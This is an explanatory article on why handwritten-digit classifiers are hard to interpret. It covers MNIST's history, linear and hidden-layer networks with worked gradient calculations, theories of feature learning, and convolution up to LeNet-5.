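# The black-box problem in image recognition: how classifiers learn handwritten digits and why their grounds are hard to read

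## What does it mean to call a digit recogniser a black box?

A digit recogniser is a program that takes a picture of one handwritten digit and returns a label from 0 to 9. Banks use these programs to process cheques, and post offices use them to read addresses. Most digit recognisers today are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets these numbers by working through many pictures labelled with the correct digit.

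A small digit network can be inspected in full, although the common name "black box" suggests a sealed case. Anyone who has the file can print every number in it, feed in a picture of a 7 and follow the arithmetic from the pixels to the answer. But no line of the printout corresponds to "there is a bar across the top", or to anything else a person would accept as a reason. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, describe the same puzzle for networks that sort photographs or play the board game Go. Researchers have a complete description of the computation, but they cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the numbers and operations.

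### Pictures, labels and MNIST

To a computer, a greyscale picture is a grid of numbers. Each number, called a pixel intensity, records how much ink is in one small square of the image, here from 0 for blank paper to 1 for full ink. A picture 28 pixels wide and 28 high is therefore a list of 784 numbers. The picture's label is the digit it shows.

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Researchers who build one divide their labelled pictures into a training set, which the program learns from, and a test set, which they withhold until the end. They use separate test pictures because a program that had merely stored its training pictures would score perfectly on those and might fail on all others. Accuracy is the share of test pictures that the program labels correctly. Random guessing gets about 10 percent on digits. The online textbook *Neural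 Networks and Deep Learning*, in its chapter *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, reports 22.25 percent for a simple method that measures how dark the picture is overall and picks the digit whose average darkness is closest.

The standard image set for this work is MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. It was developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories in the 1990s, after earlier collections had proved inadequate. *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, describes these earlier attempts. The first collection held 1,200 digits written by twelve friends, and it was too easy, with programs soon passing 99 percent accuracy. The second used digits cut from postal codes on American mail. An automatic cutter had damaged about 2 percent of the test images, so the upright of a 7 might appear alone and look like a mislabelled 1. The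 test set was also too small to rank programs reliably, since an error rate of 3 percent on 2,007 images means only about 60 mistakes.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then released a much bigger collection and ran a competition on it. Competitors with error rates below 1 percent on digits like those they had trained on did far worse on the official test. Paid census workers had written the training digits, while the test digits came from high-school students, whom LeCun and colleagues call "uncooperative". So the Bell Laboratories group mixed the two sources. They put the digits of 250 students into a new training set and those of the other 250 into a new test set, then filled out both with census workers' digits. The result was named MNIST, for "modified NIST". According to *The MNIST Database*, the page from which LeCun, Cortes and Burges distributed the set,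 they also shrank each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, placed its centre of mass at the middle of a 28 by 28 field, and made sure that no writer appeared in both sets.

*Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) dates MNIST's creation to 1994 and reports that the exact processing steps had since been lost, along with 50,000 further test digits that the creators never distributed. Yadav and Bottou rebuilt the missing digits from the NIST originals and used them to check whether the published scores still meant anything after twenty-five years of competition on the same 10,000 images. A network with one layer of 800 hidden neurons misread 1.61 percent of the familiar images and 2.02 percent of the recovered ones, and the ranking of the methods hardly changed. Published MNIST accuracies are therefore probably slightly too high, but comparisons between programs remain valid. Researchers still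 use the NIST handwriting. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025) regroups the digits by writer to make new tests on numbers of several digits.

### Inside a small network

The textbook's digit network is small enough to describe completely. Its basic unit is the neuron, a short calculation named by loose analogy with brain cells. A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, a learned number that sets how strongly that input counts and in which direction. It adds the products and another learned number, the bias, then passes the total through an S-shaped curve that converts it to a value between 0 and 1. A large positive total comes out close to 1, and a very negative one close to 0.

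These neurons are arranged in layers. The 784 pixel intensities feed 30 neurons, and those 30 feed ten more, one for each digit. The network's answer is the digit whose output neuron has the highest value. The 30 neurons in between form a hidden layer. Their values can all be inspected; "hidden" means only that they are neither inputs nor outputs, and that the training data give no target values for them. The label on each picture sets targets only for the ten outputs.

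The network has 784 × 30 weights between the pixels and the hidden layer and 30 × 10 between the hidden layer and the outputs, for a total of 23,820. Adding the 40 biases brings the total to 23,860 numbers. The program that trains the network is 74 lines long. At its best, this version labelled 9,542 of the 10,000 test images correctly.

A person could do the network's calculations for one picture by hand in about 66 hours, at ten seconds per multiplication. The result would be ten numbers, one for each digit, with the largest for 7, but the person would still not know why 7 scored highest.

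A single pixel in the top bar of the 7, for example, has thirty weights, one for each hidden neuron, and each hidden neuron has its own weight into the output for 7. The pixel's ink therefore affects that output along thirty paths, some raising it and others lowering it. How much each path matters depends on where the hidden neuron is on its S-shaped curve, because near either end a little more ink changes almost nothing. The neuron's position on the curve depends in turn on the other 783 pixels. So how much the pixel counts towards a 7 varies from one picture to the next, even though every quantity involved can be inspected.

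The difficulty mostly goes away without the hidden layer. In a linear classifier, each weight links one pixel to one digit, so a person can display the 784 weights for "7" as a picture and see which pixels count for a 7 and which count against it. *The MNIST Database* lists an error rate of 12.0 percent for a linear classifier and 4.7 percent for a network with 300 hidden neurons. In this comparison, at least, adding the hidden layer removes more than half of the errors but makes the weights unreadable.

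### Secrecy, skill and mismatch

This condition is usually called opacity, meaning that a person cannot tell how or why a given input led to a given output. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell argued that the word covers three situations. A company or government may keep its program secret. The program may be available, but most people lack the technical skill to read it. Or the mathematics may not match the way people reason. Training adjusts many quantities together, in whatever combination lowers the error, whereas people reason with a few at a time and want each to mean something.

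The remedy depends on which of these is at work. Disclosure or an outside audit can deal with secrecy, and education or a hired expert can deal with lack of skill. A bank's cheque reader may well be opaque in all three ways, but the textbook network is opaque only because of the mismatch. Its training images are public, its code fits on a couple of pages, its weights can be printed, and running it takes only multiplication, addition and one curve. Someone who has all this and can follow the arithmetic still can't tell why the network reads a digit as it does. The network is therefore useful for studying the mismatch separately from the other two kinds of opacity.

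*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) offers an explanation of how a system can be opaque to someone who knows every number in it. It starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, which says that a system is opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the elements a person could cite to explain the output. For most people and most purposes, individual weights are the wrong kind of element, because what a network has learned about its inputs often does not correspond to single weights. Someone can therefore know all 23,860 numbers without knowing the few facts that would explain the output.

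It is less certain that such a handful exists. Lillicrap and Kording think that understanding, at least as people have achieved it so far, requires a compact description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough for unbeatable play, and anyone who learns them understands how to play. Go has no known summary like this. They put even MNIST networks, which they call "somewhat trivial", in the same category as Go, since nobody could readily compress one into a form that people can read. Their support for the claim about digits is limited, because they cite only one attempt, from 2017, to convert a network into a decision tree, and a failure to find a short description doesn't show that there is none. They also allow that someone may one day find an intermediate language in which trained networks make sense.

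### What "why was this a 7?" can ask

Part of the confusion about black boxes arises because the question "Why was this a 7?" can mean at least three different things.

One kind of explanation identifies which pixels mattered in classifying a particular image. Someone whose cheque the bank has misread probably wants this kind, to learn whether the error came from a smudge or from the way they cross their sevens. The explanation might be a copy of the image with those pixels marked.

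The question may also be what procedure the network follows. The answer has to cover pictures in general, so a list of the important pixels in one picture is not enough. Two networks might depend on the same top bar and slanting stroke of a 7, but one might compare the whole image with something like a stencil, while the other finds the strokes separately and then combines them. They would agree on this picture but could disagree on the next. The textbook's guess about its own network is that separate hidden neurons detect separate pieces of a 0 and the output neuron checks that all the pieces are there, but it warns that a trained network need not work this way.

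The question can also be why training produced this procedure rather than another. In one sense this is the easiest of the three questions, and Lillicrap and Kording recommend it for that reason. The code that trains a network is short and can be taught to students, and engineers can use it to see what to change. But someone can understand the code without understanding why it gave this result. Training starts from random weights, so running the same 74 lines twice on the same images will generally produce different final weights. In the 1990s LeCun and colleagues found it "somewhat of a mystery" that a network with about 123,300 weights, trained on only 60,000 images, did well on new digits. They offered a conjecture about the early phase of training, when the weights are small, and asked for better theory.

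The causes can also lie where nobody has thought to look. Yadav and Bottou discovered that a rounding error in the original processing had left the average MNIST digit half a pixel off centre. Programs trained on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on the standard test. An MNIST network's weights are therefore partly the result of a small error in image-processing code from 1994, which nobody could have found just by looking at the digits.

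Zednik borrows a scheme of what, why, how and where questions from the vision scientist David Marr, and points out that different people need different questions answered. An engineer and a customer can both complain that a system is opaque, but an explanation that satisfies one may be useless to the other. A method for "opening the black box" can therefore answer one of these questions without answering the others.

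### Why digits, and a limit

Digits are convenient for studying this problem. The data are free, and in 2015 an ordinary computer could train the textbook network in a few minutes, so anyone who doubts a result can repeat it. More importantly, nearly every reader is an expert at recognising digits. If a method reports that a blank corner made the network classify an image as a 7, readers can see that this is odd without asking a specialist, such as a radiologist or a lawyer. The drawbacks are that MNIST is tidy, with each digit already cut out of its surroundings, scaled and centred, and that a finding about a network with 23,860 parameters may not carry over to one with billions.

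People cannot fully explain how they recognise digits either. According to *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, nearly all of the work of seeing happens unconsciously, and a rule such as "a 9 has a loop at the top and a stroke at the lower right" seems obvious until a programmer tries to make it exact and runs into exceptions and special cases. A person who says "it's a 7 because of the bar" has pointed to something in the picture that another reader can check. That is a fair answer to the question about pixels, but probably a poor account of the procedure in the person's head. Some people conclude that it is unfair to ask more of a machine, but the network does not give even this kind of reason. It returns ten numbers, and somebody else has to work out what in the picture they depended on.

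## How does training turn labelled pixels into a classifier?

Training repeats one cycle many thousands of times. A program runs the classifier on some labelled pictures, computes a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the answers were, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The cycle is the same when the classifier has a hidden layer, but it is easiest to follow in a linear classifier.

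### Ten scores from 784 pixels

A linear digit classifier has 784 weights and one bias for each digit, or 7,850 numbers in all. Write $x_i$ for the intensity of pixel $i$, and $w_{ki}$ for the weight from that pixel to digit $k$. The raw score for the digit, called its logit, is

$$z_k = b_k + \sum_{i=1}^{784} w_{ki}\,x_i$$

Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the ten of them into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so that the results are all positive and add up to 1:

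$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=0}^{9} e^{z_j}}$$

The loss then compares the probabilities with the label. The usual choice is the cross-entropy,

$$L = -\sum_{k=0}^{9} y_k \ln p_k = -\ln p_t$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct digit $t$ and 0 for the other nine. The loss is 0 if the classifier gives the correct digit a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. An untrained classifier that spreads its probability evenly over the ten digits has a loss of 2.30.

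The online guide ml4a shows each digit's weights as a picture, from black for the lowest weight to white for the highest. The weights for 0 look like a blurry 0, with a bright ring where zeros usually have ink and a dark middle where other digits often have ink but zeros don't. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) includes the same kind of picture for each digit. Each picture works as a template, because ink on its bright parts raises the digit's logit and ink on its dark parts lowers it.

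For this classifier, we can calculate exactly how much each pixel counted towards a 7, because pixel $i$ added $w_{7i}x_i$ to the logit for 7. However, softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same picture to all ten templates would leave every probability unchanged. The template for 7 therefore means little by itself. The choice between a 7 and a 1 depends on the difference between their templates, and pixel $i$ contributes $(w_{7i}-w_{1i})\,x_i$ to the logit for 7 minus the logit for 1.

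### One training step

Suppose the picture shows a 9, and the classifier currently gives logits of 2.0 for 4, 1.0 for 9 and 0.1 for 7. (Leaving out the other seven digits keeps the arithmetic short.) Raising $e$ to these powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and dividing by their total gives probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. The classifier's answer is 4, which is wrong, and its loss is $-\ln 0.242 = 1.417$.

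To reduce the loss, the program needs to know how fast the loss would change if each weight went up slightly. This list of rates is called the gradient. For softmax with cross-entropy it is very simple. The loss can be rewritten as $-z_t + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and its rate of change with respect to the logit $z_k$ is $p_k - y_k$. A weight affects the logit in proportion to the pixel's intensity, so

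$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ki}} = (p_k - y_k)\,x_i$$

Gradient descent multiplies each of these rates by a small number, the step size, and subtracts the result from the weight. For a pixel of intensity 0.8 and a step size of 0.1, the changes are:

| Digit | Logit | Probability | Target | Probability minus target | Change in the pixel's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.659 | 0 | 0.659 | −0.053 |
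| 9 | 1.0 | 0.242 | 1 | −0.758 | +0.061 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0 | 0.099 | −0.008 |

The weight to 4 falls much further than the weight to 7 because the error on 4 was larger. The three changes add up to zero, so the pixel loses as much evidence for 4 and 7 combined as it gains for 9. A pixel with no ink has $x_i = 0$, so none of its weights change. If a corner pixel is blank in every training picture, its weights keep their random starting values, and the printout includes those values even though no picture influenced them.

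These changes are small, but hundreds of them act together. If the 9 had 100 pixels of intensity 0.8 and the rest were blank, this one step would move the logits to about 5.9 for 9, −2.3 for 4 and −0.5 for 7. The classifier would then get this picture right, but the new weights would also apply to every 4 with ink in the same places. Programs therefore average the gradient over a batch of pictures and often take smaller steps. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) trains a small digit network with batches of 64 and a step size of 0.001. At that batch size, one pass through the 60,000 training images takes 938 steps.

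### Why ten templates stall near 92 percent

*Learning a Code* (2018) reports 92.8 percent accuracy on the test images for a classifier of this kind, and Knet's *Softmax Classification*, a tutorial for a programming library, reports 91.8 percent. (The 12.0 percent error rate on the MNIST page belongs to an older linear classifier, and the difference probably comes from how its makers trained it.)

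More training would help very little. In the Knet run, test accuracy exceeded 90 percent after the first pass through the data, and the next 99 passes added little more than one percentage point. Even on its own training images, the classifier finished at only 92.8 percent. It is too simple to fit those images, so a shortage of examples can't explain its errors on them.

Hajnal (2026), in *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset*, tested whether any choice of weights could separate the digits perfectly. For each of the 45 pairs of digits, Hajnal gave a solver all the conditions that separating weights would have to meet. The solver either finds such weights or proves that none exist, whereas a failed training run might only mean that training stopped too early. Seven pairs in the training set were inseparable: 2–3, 2–8, 3–5, 3–8, 4–9, 5–8 and 7–9. This rules out a perfect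 set of ten templates. If one existed, subtracting its template for 4 from its template for 9 would give weights that separate every 4 from every 9.

Hajnal's result doesn't explain the size of the shortfall, because a few odd or mislabelled images can make a pair inseparable. In the much smaller test set, all 45 pairs can be separated. Much of the shortfall probably comes from the variety of handwriting. Some people put a bar through the stem of a 7 and others don't, but the classifier has only one weight for each pixel in that area. A high weight there would count towards a 7 even when the ink belongs to a 4 or 9, and a low one would count against barred 7s. The trained weights are a compromise between the two styles. Johnson (2022) gives a more vivid example in lecture slides on photographs, a template for "horse" with two heads.

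The significance of a pixel also depends on the ink around it. Ink across the top of an open 4 closes the loop and makes it a 9, while in a 7 the same ink belongs to the bar. A linear classifier adds the same amount to each logit in both cases. Two pixels are enough to show the limitation. Let each be either blank (0) or inked (1), and suppose that the score should be positive when the two match and negative when they differ. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and bias $b$, the matching cases require

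$$b > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad w_1 + w_2 + b > 0$$

and the differing cases require

$$w_1 + b < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad w_2 + b < 0$$

Adding the first two conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$, while adding the last two gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b < 0$, so no weights can satisfy both. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026) includes a version of this pattern among its hard cases. Another of its hard cases is a class that forms three separate clusters, which is roughly the problem of the barred 7.

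Templates also work poorly when a digit is shifted, turned or resized, because its ink then falls on different weights. *Collaborative creativity with Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) attributes its linear classifier's poor results to this. Convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the whole image, partly solve this problem.

### Adding a hidden layer

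A hidden layer lets the network compute some intermediate quantities from the pixels and base the ten scores on those. Write $u_{ji}$ for the weight from pixel $i$ to hidden neuron $j$, and $v_{kj}$ for the weight from that neuron to digit $k$. The forward pass is

$$a_j = c_j + \sum_i u_{ji}\,x_i, \qquad h_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j}}, \qquad z_k = b_k + \sum_j v_{kj}\,h_j$$

with the same softmax and cross-entropy as before. The middle formula is the S-shaped curve, and the whole gain depends on it. Without the curve, each logit would again be a weighted sum of the pixels, and the two layers could do nothing that ten templates cannot.

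With the curve, the network can use combinations of pixels. One hidden neuron could respond to barred 7s and another to plain ones, and the output for 7 could add their responses, so the two styles wouldn't have to share a template. In the words of ml4a, the network can learn "different kinds of zeros". *Deep Learning for Physicists* puts the accuracy of a network with a few hundred hidden neurons at about 95 to 98 percent, compared with about 90 percent for a linear model.

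Training now has to adjust the weights into the hidden layer as well, though these affect the loss only indirectly. In principle, a program could nudge each weight in turn and run the network again to see what happened, but for the textbook's digit network that would take 23,860 extra runs per picture. Backpropagation gets all the rates of change from a single pass backwards through the network. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, made the method widely known, and they credit David Parker and Yann LeCun with finding variants of it independently. They measured error by squared differences. With cross-entropy, the backward pass begins with the same error as in the linear classifier:

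$$\delta_k = p_k - y_k, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_{kj}} = \delta_k\,h_j$$

It then carries the errors back through the outgoing weights of each hidden neuron:

$$\varepsilon_j = h_j(1-h_j)\sum_k v_{kj}\,\delta_k, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_{ji}} = \varepsilon_j\,x_i$$

The sum measures how the loss would change if the hidden neuron's value increased. The factor $h_j(1-h_j)$ is the slope of the S-shaped curve, which is nearly zero at both ends, so a neuron whose value is close to 0 or 1 hardly changes. In a deeper network, the program repeats this calculation layer by layer.

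For the same picture of a 9, a hidden neuron might have a value of 0.6 and weights of −0.5, 1.0 and 0.2 to the outputs for 4, 9 and 7. The errors at those outputs are 0.659, −0.758 and 0.099. Multiplying each error by its weight and adding the results gives −1.07, and multiplying that by the slope of 0.24 gives −0.26. With a step size of 0.1, the weight into this neuron from a pixel of intensity 0.8 goes up by about 0.02. If the three outgoing weights had the opposite signs, it would go down by the same amount. The same picture can therefore raise or lower a hidden neuron's incoming weights, depending on its outgoing weights at that moment, which began as random numbers.

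### No targets inside the network

In all of these formulas, the label appears only in $y_k$, at the ten outputs. The loss is low when the correct digit gets a high probability, regardless of how the hidden neurons contributed to it. Rumelhart and colleagues describe the desired states of hidden units as "not specified by the task", and say that the learning procedure in effect determines what the units should represent. Backpropagation produces an error signal for each hidden neuron, but the signal gives only a direction in which to change on the current batch. It doesn't specify a feature, such as "top bar", for the neuron to detect.

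The labels don't determine which hidden neuron does which job. Swapping two hidden neurons along with all their weights leaves every output the same, so a network with 30 of them has about $2.7 \times 10^{32}$ equivalent arrangements. If all the weights started out equal, every hidden neuron would receive the same corrections and remain identical to the others. Rumelhart and colleagues avoided this by starting from small random weights, so chance partly determines what each neuron ends up doing. They also warned that gradient descent might get stuck in a poor solution, though in their experience this rarely happened, and extra connections seemed to help avoid it.

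Training can find a solution that a person can follow. One of their test problems was to decide whether a row of six on-or-off inputs was symmetrical about its middle. As with the two matching pixels, no single input is evidence either way. A network with two hidden neurons had found a readable solution after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns. In each hidden neuron, inputs at mirror-image positions had weights of equal size and opposite sign, so a symmetrical pattern cancelled to zero. The weights on each side of the middle were in the ratio 1:2:4, which gave every half-pattern a different total, so no asymmetrical pattern could cancel. Corresponding weights in the two neurons had opposite signs, so any asymmetry switched one neuron on, and that neuron suppressed the output.

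Another of their networks learned facts about relatives in two family trees, one English and one Italian. One hidden neuron came to separate the English from the Italians, and another tracked each person's generation, although the input identified each person only by a separate unit. The network also answered correctly on the four facts they had left out of training. These hidden neurons matched ideas that people already had. But both problems were tiny and had a simple structure, and the researchers had also made the family-tree weights shrink slightly at each step so that they would be easier to interpret. The ordinary loss for digits has no such term, so it is no lower for a hidden neuron that matches a stroke than for one that does not, provided that the ten probabilities are the same.

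### What theory can predict about the result

The starting weights, the pictures and the update rule determine what the hidden neurons will respond to, so in principle someone could work this out without running the training. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a theory for making such predictions is on its way. They think the main obstacle is complexity rather than "opacity", because nothing is concealed. Researchers can record every weight at every step, but the weights interact in too many ways for anyone to follow them all. This is close to what Burrell called a mismatch with human reasoning, so they and Burrell disagree mostly about whether to call the problem opacity.

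The best results concern the order in which networks learn. A network with several layers but no nonlinear step between them can compute only what ten templates can. Its training is still complicated, but it can be solved exactly under certain assumptions. Such networks learn the strongest relationships between input and output first. Ordinary networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones. This fits a conjecture LeCun and colleagues made in the 1990s, that the small weights at the start of training make a large network act like a much simpler one for a while. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) extends the idea to networks with one hidden layer and very small starting weights. According to the paper, the loss stays level while inactive neurons line up with useful features, then drops when one of them becomes active. The theory predicts the order, timing and size of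 these drops.

Theory also shows that a network can learn its task while its hidden neurons barely change. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network of 200 hidden neurons learned to imitate one with three. When the researchers scaled the larger network's output down, its weights grew and gathered around the directions used by the three neurons. When they scaled the output up, the loss still fell, but the hidden weights hardly moved from their random starting values. It would be pointless to look for meaning in the hidden neurons in this second case, but you couldn't tell that from the falling loss.

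In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) study how much data training needs. They assume that the correct answer depends on only a few directions in the input. For a class of networks with one hidden layer, they derive a threshold, measured in training examples per input value, that determines whether gradient descent finds those directions. MNIST has about 77 training images per pixel, but the threshold depends on how the data are distributed, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of handwriting.

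Some predictions carry over to realistic classifiers, but they describe totals and averages. Late in training, the hidden-layer values for pictures of one class tend to bunch tightly around their average, and the averages for the different classes end up equally far apart. Simon and colleagues report that theory can explain this pattern for cross-entropy when training also shrinks the weights slightly. They also describe an approximate but often accurate rule that relates the first-layer weights to the network's average sensitivity to changes in its input. For a digit network, this would indicate which combinations of pixels the layer as a whole responds to most. But the rule describes a sum over all the neurons, and many different sets of neurons give the same sum, so it doesn't reveal what any one of them detects.

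Theory cannot yet predict the individual quantities for a network trained on real digits. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) points out that the most complete theory describes learned features only through equations for summary quantities and does not compute the features themselves. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) proposes a simplified model of training, in which each layer keeps the directions most strongly related to the labels, because there is still no simple account of how real networks choose their features. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (2026) compares two-layer networks after one and two steps of gradient descent, while a single pass through MNIST can take 938 steps.

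There is also no agreed mathematical definition of a "feature", which Simon and colleagues list among the field's open problems. They hope to see such problems solved within a decade. But they expect a theory of training to be too low-level to explain on its own what the parts of a network mean to a person, and they look to researchers who study the internal workings of trained networks for that explanation.

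## What does convolution change?

The digit networks described so far do not use the layout of the pixels. Each hidden neuron has a separate weight for every pixel, with nothing to mark which pixels are neighbours. If someone shuffled the pixels of every MNIST image in the same way, people could no longer read the digits, but such a network would learn them just as well. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) count this as a defect in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, because neighbouring pixels in real images are closely related and together form edges and corners.

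Fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer, also have a problem with position. A network of such layers could learn to find the corner of a 7 wherever it falls, but it would probably need several neurons with similar weights, one for each place, and enough training pictures to teach them all.

Convolution addresses both problems. A convolutional layer applies the same filter, a small grid of weights that covers only a few neighbouring pixels, at every position in the image.

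### One filter at every position

Consider this 3 by 3 filter:

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

A program applies the filter to a 3 by 3 patch of the image by multiplying each weight by the pixel underneath and adding the nine products. If the right-hand column of the patch is full ink and the rest is blank, the result is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If the patch is uniform, whether blank or solid ink, the left and right columns cancel and the result is 0. Ink in the left-hand column alone gives −3. The filter therefore measures how much the ink increases from left to right, regardless of how dark the patch is overall.

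The program then moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats the sum. A 28 by 28 image has 26 by 26 positions for a filter of this size, and the results form a grid called a feature map. An upright stroke one pixel wide produces a line of 3s just to the left of the stroke, 0s on the stroke itself and −3s just to its right. The map is 0 along the top bar of a 7, except near the ends, because each patch has as much ink on its left as on its right. Detecting the bar requires a different filter, with −1, 0 and 1 in rows instead of columns, so a convolutional layer has several filters and makes a map with each.

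In symbols, the value of a map at row $r$ and column $c$ is

$$m_{rc} = f\Big(b + \sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,x_{r+i,\,c+j}\Big)$$

where the $w_{ij}$ are the filter's weights, $b$ is its bias and $f$ is an S-shaped curve. Each value in the map is the output of an ordinary neuron with two restrictions. The neuron has weights only for the pixels under the filter, which make up its receptive field, and it has the same weights as every other neuron in the map. The second restriction is called weight sharing.

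Training sets the filter's weights by backpropagation, with one change. The program works out the corrections for each neuron in the map as if its weights were its own, and then adds them up over all positions:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}} = \sum_{r,c} \varepsilon_{rc}\,x_{r+i,\,c+j}$$

A single picture can therefore correct one filter using hundreds of positions in the image. Training also adjusts all of the shared filter's weights, because the filter passes over the ink as well as the blank corners. In a fully connected network, the weights from a corner pixel that is always blank keep their random starting values.

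Because of weight sharing, moving a digit two pixels to the right moves its feature maps two pixels to the right and otherwise leaves them unchanged. Weight sharing does not have this effect when a digit is rotated or enlarged.

### From the neocognitron to postal codes

The idea came partly from research on animal vision. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described two types of neuron in the visual cortex of cats. Simple cells respond to a line or edge at a particular angle in a small area, and complex cells tolerate some change in its position. In 1979 Kunihiko Fukushima proposed the neocognitron, a network with a similar arrangement. Its layers alternate between cells that detect local features and cells that still respond when a feature has moved slightly. Researchers used it to recognise handwritten Japanese characters. *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields* (2021) calls it arguably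 the first convolutional network to borrow receptive fields from neuroscience. The neocognitron learned its filters without labels, since nobody then had a practical way to train all the layers of such a network together from labelled examples.

The Bell Laboratories group began with hand-designed filters. In its 1988 network for postal digits, only the later layers learned from data. In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) kept the convolution but used backpropagation to learn the filters. The new network performed slightly better than the old one, although its designers had built in much less specific information about digits.

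The change also made the network harder to understand. An engineer who writes a filter by hand knows what it is meant to detect, but has to examine a learned filter to find out what it detects. LeCun and colleagues reported that some of their learned filters resembled detectors known from biology and from earlier character readers. One type estimated how quickly the ink changes across a patch, as the −1, 0, 1 filter does. They did not interpret the other filters.

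One convolutional network took a 16 by 16 image and applied twelve 5 by 5 filters, moving each two pixels at a time. A second convolutional layer combined the resulting maps, followed by 30 ordinary hidden neurons and ten outputs. The network had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 separate learned numbers. After training on 7,291 digits from mail that passed through the Buffalo post office, it misread 102 of 2,007 test digits, or 5.0 percent. A fully connected network with 40 hidden neurons and 10,690 learned numbers misread 8.1 percent.

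LeCun had seen a larger effect in a smaller experiment, with five networks that all learned their training pictures perfectly. On test pictures, a network with no hidden layer and 2,570 learned numbers scored 80.0 percent, while one with two convolutional layers and 1,060 learned numbers scored 98.4 percent. But the test suited convolution unusually well, because many test pictures were shifted copies of training pictures. The pictures came from 120 digits drawn with a mouse, each copied in four horizontal positions, and were then divided at random into training and test sets.

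### LeNet-5, layer by layer

The group's best-known network is LeNet-5, which by 1998 was part of a commercial cheque reader. Its input is an MNIST image with a blank border that brings it to 32 by 32 pixels, so that even a stroke near the edge of the original image can fall in the middle of a late neuron's receptive field.

| Layer | Operation | Output | Learned numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Six 5 by 5 filters | 6 maps of 28 by 28 | 156 |
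| S2 | Averages 2 by 2 blocks | 6 maps of 14 by 14 | 12 |
| C3 | 5 by 5 filters across several S2 maps | 16 maps of 10 by 10 | 1,516 |
| S4 | Averages 2 by 2 blocks | 16 maps of 5 by 5 | 32 |
| C5 | 5 by 5 filters across all S4 maps | 120 values | 48,120 |
| F6 | Fully connected | 84 values | 10,164 |
| Output | Compares F6 with ten stored patterns | 10 distances | None at first |

Each filter in C1 has 25 weights and a bias, so the six filters have 6 × 26 = 156 parameters. The layer produces 6 × 28 × 28 = 4,704 values. A fully connected layer with the same output would need 1,024 weights and a bias for each value, or about 4.8 million parameters. Restricting each neuron to a 5 by 5 patch would reduce this to 122,304, and using the same weights and bias at every position within a filter reduces it to 156.

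In C3, six of the maps take input from three S2 maps each, nine from four, and one from all six. LeCun and colleagues left out the other connections partly to save computation, but mainly so that maps with different inputs would have to learn different features. Random starting weights serve the same purpose in an ordinary hidden layer.

C5 is called a convolutional layer, but it is fully connected when the input is a single digit. Its filters are 5 by 5, the same size as the maps they cover, so each filter has only one position. Together C5 and F6 hold 58,284 of the network's 60,000 learned numbers, or 97 percent. The filters that move across an image, in C1 and C3, account for 1,672. Convolution makes the early layers compact, but most of LeNet-5's learned numbers are in fully connected layers, like those in the textbook network.

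The output layer is unusual in that it stores a pattern of 84 values for each digit, all −1 or +1, which form a stylised 7-by-12 drawing of the digit. The digit's score is the squared distance between this pattern and the 84 values in F6, and the network chooses the digit with the smallest distance. F6 is therefore a partial exception to the rule that hidden neurons have no targets, because training on a picture of a 7 pushes F6 towards a small drawing of a 7. Someone could display those 84 values and recognise the digit. But the drawing would show only which answer the network was close to giving, since a neat 7 and a scrawled one should both lead to the same drawing. The designers chose these patterns to give easily confused characters, such as the letter O and the digit 0, similar codes so that a later program could correct mix-ups from context, not to make F6 readable.

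### What subsampling discards

S2 and S4 are subsampling layers, now usually called pooling layers. For each 2 by 2 block of a C1 map, S2 takes the average, multiplies it by one learned number, adds a second learned number and applies the S-shaped curve. The blocks do not overlap, so each map's 784 values become 196. Many later networks keep the largest of the four values instead of the average.

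Suppose a block contains one strong response of 3 and three responses of 0. Its average is 0.75 whichever corner the 3 is in, and four weak responses of 0.75 would give the same result. Later layers can't recover the original responses from that value.

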